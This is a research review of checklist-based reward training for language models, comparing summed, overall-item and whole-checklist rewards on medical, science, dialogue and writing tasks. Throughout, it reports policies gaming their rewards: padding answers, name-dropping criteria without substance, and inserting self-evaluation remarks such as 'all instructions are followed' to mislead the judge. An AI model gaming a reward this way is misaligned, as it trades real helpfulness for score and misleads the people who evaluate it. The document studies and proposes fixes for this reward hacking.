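The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to a medical answer. They carry 8.4% of the weight but supplied about a fifth of the total gain. Topic mentions and lists came next, ahead of specific facts, which is roughly the order one would expect if the policy met the easy criteria first. But specific facts still supplied nearly half of the gain, so the model also learned to include content worth rewarding.

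The faults were cheap as well. Becoming worse at avoiding things cost the policy 0.3 points, while presence-based criteria earned it more than 13.

The 90.2% figure somewhat overstates the reward for adding text because it includes style criteria. One of the paper's examples is clear, jargon-free language, which a writer can achieve by cutting text. Without the style group, the share is about 79%.

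Mahmoud and colleagues also examined how these scores moved together during training, comparing each checkpoint's answer with the average for its prompt so that hard and easy prompts would not distort the result. Answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53), whereas absence-based criteria showed no relation to length. This support is weaker than it may appear, because length and presence-based scores both rose as training went on, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other. Absence-based scores hardly changed, so they had little chance to correlate with anything. The researchers state that their evidence is correlational and propose changing the criteria or their weights in the next experiments.

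An editing experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives more direct evidence about why answers grew longer. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recomputed the summed reward. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, compared with about one point for a paraphrase. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The reward therefore favored adding items before training started, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the later growth in length this incentive caused.

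The incentive's effect varies by domain. In the same study, two judges working without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine, where appropriateness also fell. Both preferred the trained model in dialogue and, almost always, in writing. They disagreed about science. The paper does not firmly explain the writing result, but suggests that models trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

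Checklist training can shorten answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment with 402 instruction-following prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. The average answer to the validation prompts shrank by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The difference might arise because a short checklist leaves fewer items to guess at, or because instructions can limit what belongs in an answer. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

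### How far to trust the rubric-free verdict

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model per setting, so their confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The medical result is unlikely to be an accident of one run, because Ryu and colleagues repeated it and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three training seeds. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the untrained model won about 78% of comparisons in one study and nearly all in another.

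The judge prompt is a bigger concern. Judges must rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety separately before giving an overall score, and the conciseness and relevance ratings explicitly penalize padding. Judges must also count false claims, and score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they closely match the trained model's usual failings. Judges with a more neutral prompt might favour the untrained model less.

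Counting errors also penalizes length. On the factual scale, one or two wrong claims earn a 5 and five or more earn a 1. An answer with 2 errors in 20 claims would score 5 and one with 6 errors in 60 would score 1, though a tenth of the claims are wrong in both. As the policy met more presence-based criteria, it made more wrong claims, but the share of its claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to those criteria. Some of the fall in factual correctness may therefore reflect a larger number of claims, though the extra errors still harm a patient who acts on them.

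Ryu and colleagues warn that win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One of their other models, whose reward also included criteria for precision, wrote medical answers averaging 6,748 characters, nearly three times the untrained model's length. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues, but 88.6% under a prompt from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Ryu and colleagues did not report how the model trained on the checklist alone did under the second prompt, so the reversal may not hold under different instructions.

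*Rubric Dropout* partly defends model judges by arguing that a fixed bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't make measured quality fall while the training reward rises. The argument doesn't cover a bias against long answers, because answers lengthen during training. The penalty for length would grow with them and could lower measured quality even as the reward rises.

Ratings by human readers would help settle the matter, but few have been published. None of these medical studies asked people to compare answers from the trained and untrained models, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lists human studies as a next step. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, and it agreed with them about as well as human graders usually agree with one another. But the experts marked single criteria as met or unmet, so the check tested how well the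 panel applies a checklist, not how well it judges whole answers.

In *RubricBench* (2026), two human annotators chose the better of two answers in 100 cases, using either a human-written rubric or one generated by Gemini. They were right 92.0% of the time with the human rubrics and 61.0% with the generated ones, compared with 50% for guessing. This evidence is indirect because the answers did not come from checklist-trained models, but it makes it more plausible that a model-written checklist misled the panel and that the panel judged better without it.

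### Why detecting padding is easier than preventing it

Even if the rubric-free panel is right about padded answers, its task was easier because the policy had never been trained to win its approval. If the panel's verdict became the reward, training would reinforce whichever padded answers got past it. The panel already preferred the trained model on 77 of the 432 prompts with two clear winners, or 18%, though some of those answers may really have been better. If a judge wrongly passed 18% of padded answers, with independent errors, at least one would pass in 96% of groups of 16, and GRPO would reinforce it.

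The panel also had an easier comparison than the judge has during training. An answer of 5,778 characters looks padded beside one of 2,086. The judge has to rank answers that the same policy wrote at the same stage, and these may all be padded to a similar degree, so the ranking may depend on differences that have little to do with focus.

Using the same panel in training would also be expensive. It had three expensive models judge each pair in both orders, which takes six calls per pair. Five passes through 12,519 prompts with 16 answers each produce about a million answers, so training would need about six million judge calls. A reward normally relies on one cheaper judge, which may be easier to fool.

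Mahmoud and colleagues studied how training pressure affects judges of single criteria. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge in medicine, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training, even though the judge had agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria before training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. An overall judge might therefore remain reliable during training if it is good enough, but its accuracy on answers from before training is a poor guide to whether it will.

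## Experiments that add an overall item to the checklist

A judge that spots padding in finished answers may stop doing so once its verdict is part of the reward, so only training runs can show whether an overall item prevents padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most direct runs, which added one fixed item to medical checklists and left the rest of the training unchanged. Other projects have included general items in their rewards as a precaution, but most did not measure their effect.

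### The medical experiment

The policy was Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the study's two models, with its step-by-step "thinking" mode turned off. The researchers trained it on medical prompts and checklists from RubricHub for 300 steps of GRPO, with 64 prompts per batch and eight answers per prompt. Doubao-mini, a model from ByteDance, judged the answers. The researchers ran each setting three times with different random seeds.

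Both test scores come from HealthBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage uses the criteria HealthBench supplies for each prompt. Appropriateness uses its 34 "consensus" criteria, which are general standards written by physicians. About two of them apply to a typical prompt. Each score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, with faults counted as negative, divided by the total positive weight. The maximum score is 100.

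Training on the summed reward raised the model's coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers grew from an average of about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

The researchers repeated these runs, saved the model every 50 steps and scored each saved version on 300 prompts. Most of the loss in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

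The added item is the single yes-or-no question about whether the answer addresses the request, stays in scope and suits the asker. Under the group-count rule, a checklist with total weight $W$ and $K$ groups gives the item this weight and this share of the reward:

$$w_o=\frac{W}{K},\qquad \frac{w_o}{W+w_o}=\frac{1}{K+1}$$

With $K$ between two and five, the item makes up 33% to 17% of the reward, a large share for one of about thirty criteria.

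### What the item changed

The researchers also tried the item with the whole-checklist score and with a reward that groups criteria and gives a group credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The table gives averages over the three seeds, except for the untrained model, since there is only one.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
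| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Summed | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Summed, with the item | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Whole-checklist score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Whole-checklist score, with the item | not reported | 44.1 | not reported |
| Grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Grouped criteria, with the item | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

With the summed reward, adding the overall item raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. Random seeds are unlikely to explain the difference, since the three runs with the item scored 34.5, 34.5 and 33.7, while the best run without it scored 28.4. But the gain recovered only 29% of the drop during training, and the model remained almost 20 points below its starting score.

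The gains with the other two rewards were similar, at 7.4 and 6.3 points. The item therefore seems to add something that changing how the criteria are combined doesn't. Even the best combination in the table, at 44.1, is 10 points below the untrained model.

Judged by length alone, the overall item reduced padding a little but did not stop it. Training on the summed reward had added about 8,700 characters to the average answer, and including the item cut that increase by 1,100 characters, or 13%. Answers were still three and a half times as long as before training. The precision criteria of Ryu and colleagues reduced length more in their medical runs, where answers averaged 6,748 characters instead of 9,195.

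Shorter answers don't explain the gain in appropriateness either. In a separate run without the item, the researchers halved the maximum answer length. Answers shrank to 6,800 characters, far shorter than with the item, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. The item must have changed something else about the answers. Perhaps the model put the main advice earlier or asked for missing facts more often, since the physicians' criteria reward both. The researchers did not check the answers for such changes.

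Adding the overall item did not visibly reduce coverage. Coverage rose from 32.1 to 33.7, but this is too small to count as an improvement because coverage varied by about a point between seeds. With grouped criteria, coverage rose by 0.3 on average, increasing on some seeds and decreasing on others.

This is encouraging for the remedy, because the overall item takes up to a third of the reward away from the checklist, and one might expect that to reduce coverage. One explanation is that the item mostly discouraged guesswork, which the model can leave out without losing many points.

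### Two more judges

Scores from a single judge could reflect that judge's preferences, so the researchers also had two other judges grade appropriateness. One was Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, which graded the model from only one of the three seeds in each setting.

| Judge | Untrained | Summed | Summed, with the item | Share of the loss recovered |
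|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.2 | 29% |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 72.4 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 19% |

All three judges gave higher scores with the overall item, but most of the loss remained under each. Adding the item to grouped criteria also raised scores under each judge, from 75.9 to 77.7 with Doubao-lite and from 20.3 to 22.6 with GPT-5.6-luna.

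The levels differ so much that only the direction and the rough shares are comparable. The researchers use GPT-5.6-luna only to rank models, and its ranking of eleven models closely matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's (rank correlation 0.84).

Doubao-lite is the least independent of the three judges. In 27.5% of cases on the untrained model's answers, it passed a physician criterion that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. The figure was 44% to 46% on answers from the summed-reward models. Training apparently moved the answers towards what this family of judges accepts, so the small loss measured with Doubao-lite, 8.2 points instead of 28.1, probably understates the damage.

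Doubao-lite's coverage scores also differed from the main judge's. They fell from 55.8 to 54.0 when the item was added, and they fell on every seed. This may be a real loss of coverage that the main judge's scores didn't reflect, but Doubao-lite also seems to be biased towards long answers. In two other comparisons that the researchers checked, it scored the longer variant 2.8 and 2.2 points higher on coverage, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores differed by only 0.7 and 0.8.

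All these scores depend on criteria, so a blind comparison of whole answers would be a useful addition. The study's full-length blind comparisons cover the models trained on the summed reward and on grouped criteria, but not those trained with the overall item, so it is unknown whether a judge without a rubric would prefer their answers.

### What the new reward pays for

The editing experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* helps explain why the item only partly worked. The researchers measured how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100, with and without the item.

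| Edit | Summed | Summed, with the item |
|---|---|---|
| Name something specific without discussing it | +7.3 | +3.0 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.7 |

The clearest improvement is in scoring answers that recommend a needless test. No checklist criterion penalized this, so it didn't lower the score under the plain sum. With the overall item, which is meant to catch such unlisted faults, it lowers the score by 4.6 points.

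Inserting a name into the answer also raised the reward by much less. Part of the decline occurs because the overall item takes a share of the reward. If a checklist has four groups, the ordinary criteria now supply four fifths of the reward, so a gain of 7.3 points would shrink to 5.8 even if the judge's verdict on the overall item never changed. The other 2.8 points of the decline come from the judge failing more answers on that item after the name is inserted.

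An edit that names something raises the score by 3.0 points (confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5), no longer clearly more than a harmless paraphrase raises it. With both grouped criteria and the overall-quality item, the same edit lowers the score by 3.9 points.

Deleting an answer's most important recommendation still hardly changes the training judge's verdict, even though an answer without it should fail an item on whether it answered the question. The item thus penalized some irrelevant additions without increasing the reward for the essential part of the answer.

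The trained model still wrote more than 10,000 characters, although the table might suggest that padding no longer raised the reward. One likely reason is the reward for adding correct and relevant material that nobody had requested. The researchers tested this edit only without the overall item, and it raised the summed reward in medicine by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming something did.

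By a rough calculation, the item could not have cancelled that. With four groups again, the item is worth a fifth of the reward, and the added material would still earn about 18 points from the ordinary criteria. The training judge passed only 46% of the unedited answers on the item, so even if it failed every expanded answer, the average loss would be 46% of 20 points, or about 9, leaving a net gain of about 9. With two groups the gain and the loss would be about equal, and with three or more the expansion would raise the reward.

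The calculation can't predict a final length, because it uses averages from untrained answers and GRPO responds to differences between answers to the same prompt. It does suggest that hollow name-dropping was easier to discourage than length. With grouped criteria and the overall item, name-dropping lowered the reward at the start of training, but the model still ended up writing answers of 9,200 characters.

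### How far the medical result reaches

The researchers leave the item out of the method they recommend because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The gain of 8.2 points may therefore come partly from training on something similar to the test, and it could be smaller on another measure of quality.

The overlap should also have made it easier for the item to recover the loss, so its failure to recover 71% is stronger evidence of its limits. The overlap is only partial, since nine of the 34 consensus criteria concern how an answer handles uncertainty and four concern health data, and the item mentions neither topic. Scores by topic would show whether the gain came only from the overlapping criteria, but the study reports only the total.

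Every run, with or without the overall item, had the penalty for answers longer than 4,096 tokens (roughly 16,000 characters), which is well above the average length in either setting. The penalty grew to half of the maximum reward at 8,192 tokens, the longest answer allowed. It was the same in both settings, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But the experiment tested the item only alongside a length penalty, and the item might do worse at restraining extreme answers by itself. For the longest answers, the penalty was also stronger than the item, since failing the item costs at most a third of the reward.

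The researchers tried only one rule for setting the item's weight. Its share varies between prompts with the number of groups, but they did not compare prompts where the share was large with prompts where it was small. A heavier item might recover more of the loss, but it could just as easily reward the wrong changes, because it would give more influence to a verdict that barely changes when the key advice is missing. Finding out would require a series of runs at different weights.

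With the summed reward, most of the eventual loss of appropriateness came within 50 steps. The item might have slowed that early fall or raised the level at which it stopped, and the study can't distinguish the two because it gives only final scores for the models trained with the item. Scores from earlier checkpoints in those runs would also help, because the item's influence should fade once most of the sampled answers fail it.

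The study reports the item's effect only for the 4B model in medicine, the domain where checklist training did the most harm. It doesn't report the effect for the larger Qwen3-8B, which fell even further on the summed reward, from 62.5 to 29.5, or for science and dialogue, where the same kind of training also made answers less focused.

### A universal requirement for instruction following

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier and very similar item. The researchers trained models to follow instructions, using a checklist that a language model wrote for each request. In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. An overview can mention every point in a checklist without fulfilling any of them, so this looks like criterion-stuffing with less content.

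The researchers added one "universal requirement" to every checklist. To meet it, an answer must "directly address the request without excessive or off-topic information" and match the context, for example by being formal or friendly where the request calls for that. A 2023 project on reward models had already dealt with a similar problem by adding three fixed instructions.

The universal requirement has the maximum weight of 100, but ordinary criteria often weigh nearly as much. For a question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, the five criteria in the paper weigh 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75, so the universal requirement would make up 100/520 of the total, or 19%. For a short translation request with two criteria of weight 100, it would make up a third. These shares are in the same range as the medical item's.

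Training on these checklists improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks, including two that compare whole answers. On Arena-Hard, its win rate rose from 51.3% to 54.6%, and from 42.8% to 48.4% after a correction for style. On AlpacaEval, it rose from 33.5% to 36.2%, but only from 36.2% to 37.1% after a correction for length. Longer answers may explain part of the AlpacaEval gain, but there is no sign that style explains the Arena-Hard gain.

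None of this isolates the effect of the universal requirement, because the paper reports no run without it. Even such a run would be hard to interpret, because the judge's instructions for scoring every ordinary criterion also include checking whether the answer avoids excessive information and matches the context. Deleting the universal requirement would therefore leave the same overall test in every remaining score.

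The training method may also have prevented padding. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. They sampled two answers to each prompt from the starting model, scored both and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion. Because the judge scores no new answers during training, the model has much less opportunity to learn gradually how much text it can add without lowering its score. An overall item that prevents padding under this weaker pressure might not prevent it under GRPO.

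### Criteria against text written for the judge

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with checklists of instructions. Early in their experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge rewarded these remarks.

The researchers added two criteria to every checklist. The response must be clean, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". It must also be complete, so that its last sentence doesn't break off.

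Neither criterion measures whether the content is relevant, so an answer with twenty tidy but unnecessary paragraphs would pass both. They address text aimed at the judge, which is only one of the reasons checklist-trained answers are long.

The reward was also 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so failing any added criterion reduced the whole reward to 0. Any success here would therefore be weak evidence that the same two criteria would work in a weighted sum.

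He and colleagues trained a model without the two criteria, a test that was not run for the universal requirement. They report, without giving numbers, that this model tended to produce artifacts or overlong responses that misled the judge.

Their example is a request for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the criteria writes five jokes and stops. The other model adds a note after most of its jokes on which requirements they meet. It then writes that the whole set complies, revises one joke, and repeats the set several times until the text breaks off.

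The difference is striking, but it comes from one prompt. The researchers give no figures for how often such answers occurred, how long they were or how benchmark scores changed. They say the criteria fully solved the problem, but they base this on observation alone.

The quality of the judge also mattered. The researchers compared Llama 4 Maverick as a judge before and after fine-tuning on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with human graders from 0.515 to 0.728 (F1, where 1 is perfect). In one example, the policy trained with the weaker judge answered a request for a birthday invitation by rewriting the invitation over and over to correct the number of exclamation marks. The paper doesn't say whether that run included the two extra criteria. If it did, the weaker judge failed to enforce them in exactly the situation those criteria describe.

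### General criteria as a replacement

Gunjal and colleagues' fixed generic rubric, which weights all criteria equally, replaces the prompt-specific checklist. The experiment therefore measures what a policy learns from training without prompt-specific criteria.

The policy trained this way did worse than those trained on prompt-specific checklists. The researchers say this is because generic criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes that answers to it often contain. This is a good reason to keep the checklist, but it doesn't show whether adding general criteria to one would help. The medical test also rewards specific content. It uses HealthBench's ordinary criteria, the same kind that measure coverage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so a more focused answer that left out a few facts would tend to lose points.

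*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports a similar result from a baseline in which a judge scored whole answers without a checklist. The judge's instructions were almost the same as those in the checklist version, which asked about excessive information. After training on the baseline's scores, the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 28.8%, while the version trained with checklists rose to 36.2%. The judge's general impression was therefore a poor substitute for specific criteria.

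Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether prompt-specific pitfall criteria, which describe faults in an answer, help. A policy trained on full checklists and another trained on checklists without the pitfall criteria both scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The researchers suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard for a language model to write because it has to predict which mistakes a policy will make. An overall item doesn't require that prediction, and in the medical experiment it penalized a needless test that none of the checklists mentioned.

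## Experiments that score the checklist as a whole

Replacing a checklist with a judge's general impression worked poorly, but a reward can keep the criteria without summing their scores. The judge reads the answer alongside the full checklist and returns a single score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this score harmed appropriateness less than the sum did, but it hardly shortened the answers.

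### The first comparison

Gunjal and colleagues compared the whole-checklist score with the summed reward and a plain score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For the plain score, they gave the judge only the prompt and the answer, and it rated the answer's quality from 1 to 10. For the whole-checklist score, they also gave it the criteria and instructed it to rate quality on the same scale "based on how well it satisfies the rubrics".

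The whole-checklist score gave the best results overall. The researchers say the sum's fixed weights are easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune. Most of their figures come from an ablation in which they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain score | 23.9% |
| Plain score, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
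| Whole-checklist score, criteria written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Whole-checklist score, criteria written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Whole-checklist score, criteria written by people | 34.8% |

The 12-point gap between the plain score and the best whole-checklist score overstates what the checklist contributed, because the model that wrote those criteria could see a good answer. When both rewards had the same information, the checklist's advantage was 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. When the researchers repeated the comparison on model-written medical rubrics, the advantage ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 points, depending on which of four judge models they used.

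The ablation doesn't include the summed reward, so its figures support showing the judge a checklist but aren't enough to decide whether the judge should return one number or many.

They can't show whether padding fell, either. HealthBench also scores answers against a rubric, so a policy that learns to include more material can score higher whether or not people would want to read the result. Gunjal and colleagues did not measure length or readability. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main test, so any leniency the policy had learned to exploit would have raised its test score too.

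Their second test, GPQA-Diamond, consists of multiple-choice science questions. It doesn't reward padding, but it doesn't penalize it, since only the chosen option counts.

A further experiment tested the judges on about 3,000 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved, each paired with a worse version written by a model. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they could see a checklist, and the smallest judges improved most. But the instructions for writing the worse versions suggested removing safety warnings, adding outdated facts or replacing specific advice with generalities. They did not suggest adding correct but unnecessary material, so the result is little evidence of whether a judge with a checklist will mark down a padded answer.

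### The same criteria without the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a cleaner comparison because its whole-checklist runs changed only how the judge's verdict was converted into a reward. The medical prompts, the wording of the criteria, the training judge and the optimizer stayed the same. The table shows appropriateness at both model sizes and, for the 4B model, under all three test judges.

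| Model and test judge | Untrained | Summed | Whole-checklist | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.7 | 38% |
| 4B, GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 37% |
| 4B, Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 77.8 | 98% |
| 8B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5 | 29.5 | 47.6 | 55% |

The two judges from outside the training judge's family give very similar figures for the share recovered. Doubao-lite, which is in that family, scores the whole-checklist policy level with the untrained model and probably understates the damage again.

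The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. With the main judge, the three 4B runs scored 36.7, 36.6 and 36.8, while the three summed runs ranged from 24.3 to 28.4. The larger model recovered more of its loss but still finished 15 points below where it started, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The 4B model's answers still averaged 10,700 characters, only 1,000 fewer than with the sum. Coverage was slightly higher, so the policy didn't gain appropriateness by leaving content out. The content or its arrangement must have improved. The study's full-length blind comparisons leave out this policy too.

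### Why one number may pay less for cheap criteria

In this study, the judge for each reward received the whole checklist in a single prompt. For the summed reward, the judge returned thirty or so separate verdicts, and a formula added them up. The two rewards therefore differ in what the judge returns, and an explanation of the gain has to start with that difference. A judge that reads all the criteria together can notice that an answer has met the easy ones and missed the important one, but that doesn't explain the gain, because both judges read the criteria together.

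A coarser scale alone does not reduce the average reward for meeting another criterion. Suppose a checklist has 30 equal criteria and the judge scores in strict proportion to the number met, rounding to a whole number from 1 to 10. After the training code rescales the score to run from 0 to 1, each step is worth 1/9 and takes a little over three criteria. Meeting one more criterion raises the score only about 30% of the time, so the average gain is still 1/30, the same as when the criteria are scored separately and summed.

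Nor is dilution, the idea in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that judging many criteria together weakens the signal about each one. For a rubric with $K$ equally weighted criteria, the paper calculates that one overall comparison carries about $1/K^2$ as much information about a given criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, or 1/900 for 30 criteria. But a summed reward also combines all the criteria into a single number before it reaches the policy. Dilution also affects important criteria as much as trivial ones.

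What remains is the judge's freedom to depart from proportion. No rule obliges it to pay for the twentieth minor point at the same rate as the first, or to ignore a fault that the list omits. The editing experiment suggests that the training judge used this freedom. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the whole-checklist score of an untrained answer by 1.4 points out of 100, barely more than the 1.0 for a harmless paraphrase. On the summed reward, the same edit had earned 7.3 points. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the comparison with the paraphrase means more than the raw size.)

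Recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the whole-checklist score by 4.5 points, although no criterion prohibited it. The penalty was almost the same, 4.6 points, when the researchers added the overall item to the sum. Asking for one overall score therefore seems to bring in the judge's existing standards for a good answer, much as a written overall item would. It doesn't fully replace the written item, because adding that item as well still raised appropriateness.

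The judge was no better at penalizing answers that left out the essential part. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the whole-checklist score by 1.2 points and the sum by 0.9. Scoring the checklist as a whole largely removed the incentive to collect easy items, but it did not add an incentive to get the main decision right.

This may be why the answers still grew. Naming things is only one way to satisfy a checklist, and adding correct, relevant material that nobody requested raised the summed reward three times as much. The researchers did not try that edit on the whole-checklist score. A judge asked to rate how well an answer satisfies a long list could reasonably give a fuller answer a higher mark, and the answers' final length of 10,700 characters suggests that it did.

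*Rubric-Grounded RL* points out that separate verdicts give many more possible reward levels than a single scale, which helps to rank answers that are all partly wrong. It adds that independent errors average out across separate verdicts, but not in one overall verdict. The medical result doesn't refute this, but it suggests that a precise reward was less useful there than one that stopped giving credit for names.

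### Dialogue, science and writing

The study also trained whole-checklist policies outside medicine. To compare domains, it used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score answers to 200 prompts per domain on four general criteria: whether the answer addresses the main request first, adapts to the user's context, includes only helpful material without repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. These scores are on a different scale from the medical ones above.

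| Domain | Untrained | Summed | Whole-checklist | Runs per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 45.6 | 38.5 | 43.8 | 3 |
| Science | 52.2 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | 58.4 | 66.0 | 1 |

In dialogue, the whole-checklist score recovered about three quarters of the loss, and the worst of its three runs scored higher than the best summed run. This is also the study's best sign that the score can reduce padding itself. Most of the loss came from the criterion on unhelpful or repeated material. Recovering three quarters of the total without improving on that criterion would require the other scores to rise well above their starting levels. The study doesn't break down the whole-checklist policy's score by criterion, so the reduction in padding is an inference.

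Writing differed because training on the sum had already improved it. The whole-checklist score added another 7.6 points, with a confidence interval of 5.4 to 9.9. That interval covers variation between prompts but not between training runs, and runs trained on the sum with different seeds differed by almost 6 points on writing. One run is therefore weak evidence for the size of the gain.

Science recovered only 16% of its loss. The three runs improved on the summed reward by 3.2, 1.8 and 0.5 points, and only the 3.2-point gain was clearly above zero.

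The science criteria explain part of this. They require steps of reasoning, such as deriving the threshold energy of a reaction from a conserved quantity, and a policy can't satisfy them by just inserting a term. When the researchers added a name to untrained science answers, the summed reward didn't change in 195 of 300 cases. If the main benefit of the whole-checklist score is that it stops rewarding names, there was little for it to correct in science. Adding substance did raise the summed reward, by 10.8 points on average, but a judge giving one overall mark may well reward the same additions.

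Another explanation the researchers offer is that listing demanding criteria together verbatim overloads the judge. To score the list properly, the judge must check several derivations and weigh them against one another in a single number. It may instead score on an impression of thoroughness, which would favour long answers. This is plausible, but the amount of text can't be the problem, because the science rubrics average 7.5 criteria and the others 27 to 32. Any overload would have to come from the difficulty of each check. Science rubrics also differ in using graded levels of importance and negative weights, and the researchers acknowledge that four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

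### A single pass or fail

The researchers also tried a more extreme version, which they call $K=1$ because it puts the entire checklist into one group. A language model rewrote each checklist as a single description of what a good answer achieves, ending with a condition that would make an answer fail. The judge returned one yes or no for the whole answer.

With this reward, the 4B medical model scored 36.9 on appropriateness, level with its results from the whole-checklist score and the reward that uses two to five groups. Its answers averaged 9,600 characters, slightly shorter than with the other two. Coverage was 33.5, compared with 34.9 for the whole-checklist score and 35.0 for the groups.

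Differences of that size are close to the variation between seeds, but the coverage score from Doubao-lite was also lower, at 52.4 against 56.0 and 55.3. Doubao-lite scores long answers higher, but that can't explain much of the gap with the groups, whose answers were only 200 characters longer.

The likely cause is too little training signal. In 63% to 66% of the groups of eight sampled answers, every answer received the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Only about 23 of the 64 prompts in each batch therefore provided any signal. The study does not report whether the tied answers mostly passed or mostly failed. An easier standard would break more ties if they mostly failed, and a stricter one would if they mostly passed.

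Yes-or-no verdicts are known to produce ties, even when each answer gets many of them. When Fan and colleagues converted a judge's graded scores on each criterion to yes or no before averaging, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 31.4% with Mistral-7B as the judge, and from 84.9% to 62.8% with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. A single verdict is coarser still, since it can only divide eight answers into two sets.

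It is surprising, then, that $K=1$ did so well on appropriateness with about a third of the usual comparisons. Its answers more than tripled in length, so it probably didn't keep an untrained policy's high score just by learning less. The rewriting may have helped, because the generated description stated for the judge what would make the answer fail, and the original checklist did not. The result therefore can't be credited to the single verdict alone.

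### Comparisons that keep the sum

Some papers that appear to compare the two rewards compare something else. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its judge as "implicitly aggregated", the usual name for a whole-checklist score. The judge reads all the criteria in one pass but marks each as met or not met, and a formula adds up the marks with double weight for hard rules. That is a summed reward, so the results don't show what happens when the sum is dropped. Fan and colleagues also compare several ways of combining criteria, but each way averages separate scores.

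## Training runs that mix checklist scores with a separate quality model

A quality model separate from the checklist judge should share fewer of the judge's errors. OpenAI and Tencent have each published matched runs with and without such a model. In OpenAI's runs, it made little measurable difference on safety prompts. In Tencent's, it clearly improved creative writing, but the policy lost its gain on one instruction-following test. Neither set of runs tested whether a quality model reduces padding when the reward is a sum over a long checklist.

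### Rules added to a helpfulness score

The OpenAI team, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests briefly and politely, but to answer harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They already had a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of helpfulness. Its data contained no unsafe requests, and it failed to rank an ideal refusal above a judgmental one or even above a harmful answer. They therefore added scores for short yes-or-no statements about the answer, such as whether it apologizes or criticizes the user:

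$$R(x,y)=q(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ is a grader model's estimate of the probability that statement $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. A few of the $\phi_i$ combine several statements into a class, such as "ideal".

The researchers did not choose the weights by hand. For each prompt, a model wrote four answers whose correct order followed from the rules. If the request called for a refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. The weights then minimized the average of this loss over pairs of answers:

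$$\max\bigl(0,\;1+R(x,y_{\text{worse}})-R(x,y_{\text{better}})\bigr)$$

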